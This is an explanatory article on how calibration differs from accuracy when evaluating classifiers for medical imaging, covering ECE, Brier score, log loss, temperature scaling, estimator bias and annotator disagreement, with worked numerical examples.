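# Calibration versus accuracy in choosing AI models for medical imaging and autonomous driving

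## How do accuracy and calibration differ?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one of a set of labels. It may sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", or label a shape in a car's camera image as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a signpost. It usually also gives a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the chance that the answer is right. Its accuracy is the share of cases in which its top answer matches the reference label, which testers treat as correct. Its calibration is how closely its confidence scores match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right.

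Ranking models by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by calibration. The difference matters most on ambiguous inputs, where the evidence supports more than one label and competent annotators disagree. For example, a faint spot on a lung scan may be an early tumour or an old scar, and radiologists may disagree about which it is. No model can be reliably right about such images, but a good one can give them a low confidence score. A doctor deciding on a biopsy needs that warning more here than on an easy scan.

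### Where the confidence score comes from

Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose last layer produces one raw score for each label. Engineers call these raw scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits for one image do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

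Here zₖ is the logit of label k, and the sum runs over all labels. Suppose a network for skin lesions gives the logits 4 for "mole", 2 for "melanoma" and 0 for "wart". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network's answer is the label with the largest value, "mole", and its confidence score is that value, 0.867.

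This arithmetic does not guarantee that 87% of such answers are right. The numbers are positive and sum to 1, as probabilities must, but only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether they match how often the answers are right. For models that answer in words, evaluators either ask the model to state a confidence with its answer or compute one from the probabilities it assigned to the words of that answer.

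### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy does not depend on the confidence score once the model has picked its label. With two labels, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out, accuracy depends only on whether the probability falls on the correct side of one half. A tumour that the model scores at 0.51 therefore adds as much to the model's accuracy as one scored at 0.99.

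Discrimination is how well the scores separate one kind of case from another, such as diseased patients from healthy ones, regardless of the scores' absolute size. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It can be computed as the share of all possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

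Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can do well on it while its probabilities are badly off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They also imagine dividing every probability by 100. The AUROC would stay at 0.91 because the order would not change, but no woman would reach 10%, the operating threshold (the score above which a system acts) that clinicians often use to recommend more extensive surgery.

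We can also ask whether a model's confidence scores are higher when it is right. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical image model that was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test cases. In the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 92.67% of the time. Its scores evidently separate right answers from wrong ones to a useful degree, which overall accuracy does not measure.

Calibration has a formal definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as a condition on every confidence level p between 0 and 1:

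P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that", so among all the cases to which the model assigns confidence p, the share it gets right should be p. The model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than that share and underconfident if it is lower. A single model can be both, at different confidence levels.

Calibration applies to groups of cases, so a single case can neither satisfy nor violate it. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, because 80% is not certainty. Only a long run of days with 80% forecasts can show whether it rains on about 80% of them. In everyday speech, by contrast, people call someone overconfident about a single decision.

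The condition also covers only the top label. Silva Filho and colleagues call it confidence calibration and stress that it is much weaker than requiring all the predicted probabilities to match the observed frequencies. The difference matters to patients. The skin network above might be right on 87% of the lesions it scores at 0.867 and still rank the other diagnoses wrongly, giving melanoma the second-highest score when most of its errors turn out to be warts.

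### Reading a reliability diagram

Confidence scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so few predictions have exactly the same score. Testers therefore group predictions into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, and compute the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. A reliability diagram plots average confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means overconfidence, because the answers in that bin are right less often than their scores imply, and a point above it means underconfidence.

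Meteorologists made such comparisons long before there were neural networks. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which the forecaster gave a probability of 40 to 49% on 15 occasions. Rain followed on 8 of them, or 53%, so the point for that bin lies somewhat above the diagonal. (The horizontal axis in this case shows the forecast chance of rain instead of the chance of being right, but one reads the diagram in the same way.)

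The basic diagram doesn't show how many cases are behind each point. In the fifteen-bin diagram for *MedJev*, accuracy rises with confidence except in one bin, which holds five examples. Some researchers draw a histogram of the scores next to the diagram to show these counts.

### Three formulas

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

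ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the total number of cases, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of correct answers in that bin, and confₘ is the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average, though the value depends on how the testers choose the bins.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. They give each prediction a penalty and average the penalties, so that lower is better. Let pᵢ be the confidence attached to answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

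Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ))

A wrong answer given with confidence 0.65 receives a Brier score of 0.42 and a log loss of 1.05. At confidence 0.99, the same mistake receives 0.98 and 4.61. In this form, the Brier score cannot exceed 1, but log loss grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1, so a few very confident errors can dominate the average. Both scores also have versions that use the probabilities of all the labels. The original Brier score was one of these and ranged from 0 to 2, so it helps to check which version each paper uses before comparing their figures.

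Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was trying to solve a problem of incentives. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could hedge, stating whatever scored best instead of what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves them no reason to do so. Statisticians now call such a measure a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. A little algebra shows why the Brier score qualifies. Suppose that an answer's true chance of being right is q and the model reports p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected penalty is

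q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what the model reports. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than the true probability worsens the expected score. Log loss is also proper, and engineers commonly train networks to minimise it.

### Two models on 1,000 scans

An invented example shows how the measures can part ways. Two models, A and B, each label the same 1,000 scans.

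Model A is right on 920 scans and gives a confidence of 0.99 every time. Its reliability diagram has a single point, at a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.92, a little below the diagonal. Its ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.07.

Model B is right on 890 of 1,000 scans. It scores 800 scans at 0.95 and is right on 760 of them (95%). It scores the other 200 at 0.65 and is right on 130 (65%). Both of its points lie on the diagonal, so its ECE is 0.

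By accuracy A is the better model, by three percentage points. By ECE it is B. The Brier score, taken on whether each answer is right, comes to 0.0785 for A and 0.0835 for B, which puts A narrowly ahead again. To see where these totals come from, one can apply the algebra of the previous paragraphs to each group of predictions that share a confidence score, with the group's accuracy in the place of q. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the result in this form:

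Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ / N)(confₘ − accₘ)² + Σₘ (nₘ / N) accₘ(1 − accₘ)

The left-hand sum is the calibration error, and the right-hand sum is called refinement. This calibration error squares the gaps, whereas ECE uses their absolute values. Model A has a calibration error of 0.07² = 0.0049 and a refinement of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736. Model B has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement of 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.0835.

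| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0 |
| Calibration error within the Brier score | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Refinement | 0.0736 | 0.0835 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0785 | 0.0835 |

Calibration error is the part of the penalty that comes from attaching the wrong numbers to the groups. In principle, one can remove it by relabelling the groups, in this case by replacing A's 0.99 with 0.92. Refinement is the part that would remain. *Calibeating* (2022) describes it as the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the groups can reach. It is small when almost all the answers in each group are right or almost all are wrong, and large when the accuracy within a group is close to one half.

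The name "refinement" is a little misleading, though, because a model can have good refinement just by making few mistakes. A finer split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls standard, shows why by expressing refinement as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, and resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy. For A, uncertainty is 0.0736 and resolution is 0, since there is only one group, so refinement is also 0.0736. For B, uncertainty is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979 and resolution is 0.0144, so refinement is 0.0835.

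A's lead on the Brier score comes entirely from its 30 fewer mistakes. Its scores don't help identify which 80 scans it got wrong. B makes 110 mistakes, but 70 of them are among the 200 scans it scores at 0.65, so a radiologist would know where to look first. The Brier score gives B credit for this, but it also squares A's gap of 0.07, which reduces the penalty to 0.0049. B's two advantages together don't make up for its additional errors. Whether they should depends on how the hospital intends to use the scores.

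Real models show the same pattern. In *Confident but Unreliable*, Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026) gave multiple-choice questions about brain MRI scans to six vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Each model stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate, answering 67.0% of the questions correctly, against 56.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemma also had a slightly better Brier score (0.311 against 0.326), but Qwen had the lower ECE (0.272 against 0.307). When Gemma was wrong, its average stated confidence was 96.8, the highest of the six. Both models are far worse calibrated than the invented A, and the researchers caution that such rankings partly reflect how developers trained each model to express certainty.

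### Calibrated and useless

A buyer can't choose a model on ECE alone, because a model can have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence scores don't help the user identify doubtful scans. Suppose that model B attached a confidence of 0.89, its average accuracy, to every scan. All scans would then form a single group with a confidence and an accuracy of 0.89, so the formal condition would hold perfectly and ECE would still be 0. But the scores would no longer distinguish the 200 doubtful scans from the rest. Each scan would have the same score, which the user could already have found in the test results.

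The Brier score registers the loss, rising from 0.0835 to 0.0979, because resolution has fallen to zero. ECE does not register it at all.

This weakness has been known for as long as calibration has been measured. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) compares two experts who both count as well calibrated. One predicts only 0 or 1 and is always correct. The other, whom DeGroot calls the useless forecaster, only repeats the probability that the client already had in mind.

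Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a model can have either without the other. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* illustrates this with an image classifier that is right on 80% of one half of the images and 20% of the other, or 50% overall. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two halves are calibrated, and a user can rely on them to decide which answers to trust. A score of 0.5 for every image is also calibrated but doesn't help the user make that decision. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are badly overconfident, but they separate the two halves just as well as 0.8 and 0.2, and someone who had checked them against known answers could use them just as effectively.

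The constant score has one good use, as a baseline. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always reporting the base rate q earns a Brier score of q(1 − q). On the MRI questions, that would be 0.670 × 0.330, or about 0.22, for Gemma-4-12B and about 0.25 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models scored worse than this, at 0.311 and 0.326, because their overconfidence outweighed any information in their stated confidences.

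### Why networks drift apart from their scores, and temperature scaling

A more accurate network can be less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an early five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

Their explanation starts from the log loss that the networks minimise in training. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in those answers. That higher confidence carries over to new images, where the network is wrong more often. In one training run, log loss on the test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause, but the run shows that continued training can improve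 accuracy while worsening calibration.

They also tested remedies that leave the trained network alone. Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's confidence scores on held-out data, cases that played no part in the training, without retraining the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

softmax(z/T)ₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

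Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. A temperature above 1 moves the outputs closer together and so lowers confidence, a temperature below 1 raises it, and T = 1 changes nothing. In the skin lesion example, T = 2 turns the logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0. Softmax then gives 0.665 for "mole", 0.245 for "melanoma" and 0.090 for "wart", so the confidence score drops from 0.867 to 0.665.

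Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This cannot change which logit is largest, so the answer is still "mole" and accuracy stays the same, whatever happens to calibration. With two labels, the order of the cases by confidence also stays the same. If a network's mistakes had the same high confidence scores as its correct answers before scaling, both will have the same lower scores afterwards.

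## How reliably can calibration error be measured?

A hospital that compares two models by ECE is comparing estimates of their calibration errors from a finite test set, so some of the difference between them is due to chance. ECE is also biased upwards on small test sets, where chance makes even a perfectly calibrated model appear to have some error.

### Upward bias in small samples

Suppose that a model's confidence scores all lie close to 0.9 and that its true accuracy is 0.9 throughout. Testers sort 1,000 scans by score into ten bins of 100. The model is perfectly calibrated, but few bins will contain exactly 90 right answers. One may have 87 and another 94. The accuracy observed in a bin has a standard deviation of

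√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so a bin that is 0.03 too low and a bin that is 0.04 too high do not cancel. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the expected ECE is about 0.024, although the true error is zero. This bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases in each bin, so it would be 0.008 with 1,000 cases per bin and 0.076 with 10.

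In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores resembled those of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each and found that the estimated ECE was systematically too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, the ones a buyer would want. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that testers who use the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

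According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the bias may differ from one model to another. If it does, it can change the models' ranking. For example, a second perfectly calibrated model might give all 1,000 scans a score of exactly 0.9. The scores would all fall into one bin, so the model's expected ECE would be only 0.008. The first model would look worse by 0.016 on average, and by 0.02 or more in about a third of tests, though neither model has any calibration error.

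### The number and type of bins

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. Suppose a bin covering scores from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 scans scored at 0.81, of which the model gets 91 right, and 100 scored at 0.89, of which it gets 79 right. Every score is off by 0.10, but the bin adds nothing to ECE because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.85.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a more extreme case, in which the error alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 over 25 cycles. The true squared calibration error is 0.04, but ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of it. Chatterjee and Barber consider such rapid swings unusual in practice. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) discusses a measure that adds a penalty for wide bins, so that testers cannot lower the measured error just by merging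 bins.

The placement of the bins also affects the estimate. Most studies use 15 bins of equal width. Many networks give most images a score near 1, which leaves the lower bins nearly empty. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of cases, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins.

No single number of bins suits every test. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the true relation between confidence and accuracy, which the test is meant to discover. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived a number that grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many cases justify only twice as many bins.

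No estimator can fully avoid this problem. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem about models whose scores fill some interval around a value c. For any estimator of the squared calibration error and any sample size, some pattern of outcomes makes the average estimate wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5. Every estimate therefore relies on an assumption, usually that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

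### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

By a rough calculation, detecting a small difference in ECE between two models can take thousands of test cases. Suppose both models have an accuracy of 0.9 and are overconfident by a wide margin in every bin. All the gaps then have the same sign, so ECE is just average confidence minus accuracy. If testers try each model on its own 1,000 cases, the difference between the two measured ECEs has a standard deviation of about 0.013. Even if the models were equally overconfident, their measured ECEs would differ by 0.02 or more in about one comparison in seven. To detect a true difference of 0.02 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 3,500 cases per model, or about 14,000 for a difference of 0.01.

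Testing both models on the same scans reduces the noise in the comparison if they tend to fail on the same ones. Testers can estimate the remaining noise with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw scans at random from the test set, with replacement, and recompute the difference between the models each time. The middle 95% of a thousand or so results gives an interval. But resampling does not remove ECE's upward bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared version from an estimator that corrects for bias. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) offers a large-sample interval for the absolute version, which is harder because the absolute value has a kink at zero, where a perfectly calibrated model lies.

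Medical test sets are often far too small to measure calibration error reliably. *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration* (Dawood, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared seven versions of a network that reads heart MRI scans. When predicting which of 73 patients would respond to a pacemaker treatment, the seven versions had ECEs between 0.18 and 0.22. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1 on so few patients with 15 bins, of which a two-label model can fill at most eight. Such results cannot rank the seven versions, and the researchers call them less reliable.

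Dawood and colleagues' other task, diagnosing coronary artery disease, had 3,205 test subjects, so sampling noise was much smaller, but the measures ranked the versions differently. The version with the lowest ECE (0.39, against 0.52 for the baseline) had the highest Brier score (0.59, against 0.40). They also tried using ECE on validation data, instead of accuracy, to decide which stage of training to keep. For several versions this led to a worse ECE on the test data, though some of the differences were small.

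### Rare diseases and subgroups

Because ECE covers only the top label, it can miss errors on a rare disease. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 chest X-rays a probability of 0.90 for "normal", 0.08 for "infection" and 0.02 for "cancer". Of these X-rays, 900 are actually normal, 20 show an infection and 80 show cancer. The top label is right 90% of the time, so ECE is 0, but cancer is four times as common as the model's probabilities imply.

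Class-wise calibration closes this gap by applying the condition to every label k:

P(true label is k | probability given to k = p) = p

To compute a class-wise ECE, testers bin the probabilities for each label separately, compare them with how often that label is correct, and average the results over the labels. In the X-ray example, the errors are 0 for "normal" and 0.06 for each of the other two labels, so the average over all three is 0.04.

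Even a class-wise figure can make a serious failure look small. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0 has an error of only 0.01 for that label. Comparing the expected number of cases with the observed number makes the failure easier to see, because the model predicts none when there may be 50. Rounding can also cause calibration error. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) examines a model that reads police crash reports and gives probabilities to two decimal places. For an event that occurs in 4 reports out of 1,000, the closest probabilities it can give are 0.00 and 0.01, so some calibration error is unavoidable.

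Subgroup calibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each group of patients, such as those of one sex, at one hospital or imaged with one type of scanner. A model may be overconfident by 0.05 for women and underconfident by 0.05 for men. If the groups are equally large and have similar scores, these errors cancel out in the overall ECE.

Checking each group separately exposes such errors but brings back the sampling problem. A hospital with 100 patients has only 10 in each of ten bins. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 0.076 at that hospital, compared with 0.024 at a hospital with 1,000 patients. The smaller hospital would seem to have the worse model even if both hospitals used the same model and it worked equally well at each.

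### The clinical statisticians' approach

Medical statisticians usually avoid bins. They take the predicted probability p of a disease, convert it to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a logistic regression to the observed outcomes:

logit P(disease) = a + b × logit(p)

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. Rafe and Das trace the method to the statistician David Cox in 1958.

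A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 actually have a risk of 0.75, and those with a predicted risk of 0.1 have a risk of 0.25. For a network with two labels and an intercept of 0, the temperature that would correct the predictions is 1 divided by the slope, so a slope of 0.5 gives T = 2.

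Statisticians often fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept separately. The intercept then shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, a property called calibration-in-the-large. An intercept of −0.7 means patients with a predicted risk of 0.5 actually have a risk of about 0.33.

The calibration intercept and slope use all the cases at once, which makes them less noisy than ten separate bins, and they also show the direction of the error. But they describe a straight line, so they can miss a curved pattern. A model may overstate medium risks and understate both low and high ones and still have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. Statisticians therefore also draw a calibration curve, a smooth line of observed frequency against predicted risk, which can reveal such a pattern but needs more data.

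Rafe and Das also cite a hierarchy of calibration that Van Calster and colleagues proposed in 2016. It has four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall frequency of the disease |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 |
| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of p, a share p have the disease |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of patient characteristics used in the model |

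"Calibrated" usually means moderately calibrated. Strong calibration is unattainable in practice because most combinations of characteristics occur in only a few patients. Subgroup calibration falls between the two in strictness.

Calibration must be measured on data that is new to the model. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) notes that, on the data used to fit the model, the calibration slope is 1 and the intercept is 0 by construction. Some bootstrap methods then give a confidence interval of zero width, which looks like perfect certainty.

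### Proposed replacements for binned ECE

Researchers have proposed many other estimators. A debiased estimator subtracts the part of each bin's squared gap that chance alone would produce. Subtracting about 0.0009 per bin in the ten-bin example brings the expected result to zero. Kernel and smooth estimators replace bins with a weighted average over cases with similar scores, so the result does not jump when a score crosses a bin boundary. Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. ECE-sweep picked the method with the lowest estimated true error for seven networks, and ordinary ECE did so for three.

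Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, sorts the cases by score and subtracts each case's score from its outcome (1 or 0). It then multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and averages the products. The average is zero if the model is calibrated, and about 0.01 over any range where the model is overconfident by 0.1. The measure can therefore detect errors that alternate within a wide bin, provided neighbouring cases have similar errors. On product reviews that four models classified as positive or negative, it came closer to the reference value than binned estimates did.

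Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure how much the best available recalibration improves a model's score on held-out cases. If no recalibration improves the score, the method detects no calibration error. It can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. To compare it with other methods, they took 176 binary classifiers of tabular data and generated new outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error. The median was 0.012.

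| Estimator | Share of tests in which it was too high | Median estimate divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 88% | 1.33 |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 75% | 1.21 |
| Smooth ECE | 87% | 1.43 |
| Kernel estimator | 97% | 2.20 |
| V-ECE | 27% | 0.84 |

The debiased estimator, which applies only to squared error, was too high in 45% of tests, with a median ratio of 0.97. The kernel estimator did worst of all, so removing the bins was evidently not enough to remove the bias. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each dataset by calibration error, estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases, including binned ECE, did better than V-ECE, even though V-ECE was the most accurate. A biased measure can still rank models well if its bias is similar for all of them.

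### Does ECE hide concentrated overconfidence?

ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) argues that the gap matters more at high confidence. If answers given at 0.55 confidence are right 50% of the time, the error rate is 50% instead of the expected 45%, but if answers given at 0.95 are right 90% of the time, the error rate is 10% instead of 5%, twice what the user expects.

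Their alternative, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong answers and divides by the total number of cases:

CSR = (1/N) Σ 1/(1 − confᵢ), summed over wrong answers only

The expected CSR is 1 for a calibrated model, and overconfidence raises it. At a CSR of 10, a calibrated model would be expected to make as many errors as were observed only on a test set ten times as large. Model A from the earlier example made 80 mistakes on 1,000 scans with 0.99 confidence, so its CSR is 8, while Model B's is 1.

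Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can stay below 1/N while CSR grows without limit. For example, if the confidence of one of model B's wrong answers changes from 0.95 to 0.999999, ECE rises from 0 to only 0.00005, but CSR rises from 1 to about 1,000. The claim that ECE can hide extreme overconfidence is therefore correct.

Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise such errors. Log loss rises from 0.288 to 0.299 after that one change, but the Brier score barely moves, from 0.0835 to 0.0836, because its penalty for a single mistake cannot exceed 1. The two scores also disagree on the original comparison. The Brier score put model A slightly ahead, but log loss puts model B well ahead, at 0.288 against 0.378.

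A few confident errors can dominate CSR on real data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues applied isotonic regression, a recalibration method that can assign a confidence of exactly 1, to a model that classifies forest cover. ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.002 and the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.030, but CSR rose from 0.62 to 2,583. They had capped confidence at 1 − 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero. With about 116,000 test cases, three wrong answers at that cap account for nearly all of the 2,583. A cap of 1 − 10⁻⁶ would have reduced CSR to about 27. With the original cap, the three errors add only about 0.0005 to the average log loss, though log loss would be infinite without any cap.

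CSR can also understate the risk of very confident errors on a small test set, because such errors are rare and may not appear in it. In one simulation with perfectly calibrated scores, most of them close to 1, CSR averaged 0.48 instead of 1 on samples of 100 cases.

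## How is overconfidence on ambiguous inputs measured?

The measures in the previous sections compare each answer with one reference label. For an ambiguous input, that label is often the winner of a vote among annotators, and it doesn't show how close the vote was. A model can be almost certain about an image that divides the experts and still appear well calibrated. Testers can detect this only if they keep the individual votes.

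### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and mislabelled inputs

An ambiguous input doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct answer. If a photograph leaves unclear whether a spot is a melanoma or a harmless mole, more training images will not settle the question, and neither will a second group of dermatologists looking at the same photograph. An unfamiliar input differs from the model's training data. For example, a driving system trained only on upright lorries may fail to recognise one lying on its side, though any driver would recognise it. A mislabelled input has the wrong reference label, so a correct answer counts as a mistake.

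| Input | What fresh annotators do | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | They disagree with one another | Lower confidence, or more evidence, such as another scan |
| Unfamiliar | They agree with one another and with the reference label | More training data of the same kind |
| Mislabelled | They agree with one another but not with the reference label | A corrected label |

A confidence score alone cannot separate these cases, but repeated annotation often can. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new annotations per image for two sets of digits. The most common new label differed from the original for about 3% of images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and for about 33% in a synthetic set. One network had generated the synthetic images by blending two digits,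 and another had labelled them. When the new and original labels differ, a model marked wrong may have given the label that people chose most often.

Medical benchmarks also contain wrong labels. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had several dermatologists check suspect images in six skin-image datasets, and found mislabeled images, irrelevant images and near duplicates.

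The categories also overlap in practice. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) picked 190 skin images that all their networks had misclassified (the difficult images) and 80 that all had classified correctly (the easy ones). Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed them without seeing the reference labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with those labels was 0.61 for the easy images and 0.08 for the difficult ones. Their agreement with one another fell less, from 0.456 to 0.275. Some of the difficult images therefore probably had wrong labels or led the experts to the same wrong diagnosis, rather than dividing them. Eighteen of the 270 images were also too blurred or poor for a confident diagnosis, which a better photograph might have fixed.

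### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten dermatologists look at a skin image, and seven choose "melanoma" and three choose "mole". The voted label is "melanoma". Suppose also that two models predict "melanoma" for each of 100 images with this same split, model C with a confidence of 0.99 and model D with 0.70.

Measured against the voted labels, both models classify all 100 images correctly. Model C has an ECE of 0.01 and looks almost perfectly calibrated, while model D has an ECE of 0.30 and looks badly underconfident. But a dermatologist chosen at random from the group would diagnose melanoma from one of these images only 70% of the time. Measured against that rate, model C is overconfident by 0.29 and model D is perfectly calibrated.

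### The annotator distribution and true-label ECE

The remedy is to replace the voted label with the annotator distribution, the shares of annotators who choose each label for one input. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, write the share for label k on input x as πₖ(x). With m annotations, testers estimate it as

πₖ(x) ≈ (number of annotators who chose k) / m

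The entropy of this distribution measures how divided the annotators are:

H(x) = −Σₖ πₖ(x) ln πₖ(x)

The entropy of the annotators' labels is 0 if they all agree, 0.61 for a 70–30 split between two labels and 0.69 for an even split. With K possible labels, the maximum entropy is ln K, so dividing by ln K gives a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of labels.

Tao and colleagues then distinguish two versions of ECE. Voted-label ECE is the ordinary kind, with the voted label as the reference. For true-label ECE, they draw one label at random for each input, in proportion to the annotators' shares, and compute ECE against the drawn labels. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. Model C has a voted-label ECE of 0.01 and a true-label ECE of 0.29. Model D's figures are 0.30 and, on a large test set, close to 0. (On only 100 images model D would still get about 0.04, because averaging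 over draws does not remove the upward bias of small samples.)

The "true label" is the opinion of a randomly chosen annotator, which may differ from the diagnosis a biopsy would confirm.

### The three-cluster example

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number, can improve voted-label ECE while making true-label ECE worse. Tao and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data points that form three clusters on a plane. Annotators agree about every point in the left and right clusters. In the middle cluster, 70% of them choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the voted label is always 1. The researchers used voted labels both to train a small network and to fit the temperature.

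Voted-label ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, so a tester with only the voted labels would have recorded an improvement. But true-label ECE rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other recalibration methods, Platt scaling and histogram binning, ended with true-label ECEs of 9.70% and 9.65%. With all three methods, most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a network with complete confidence in every voted label would be overconfident by 0.30 on a third of the points, giving a true-label ECE of 10%, which is close to what all three methods produced.

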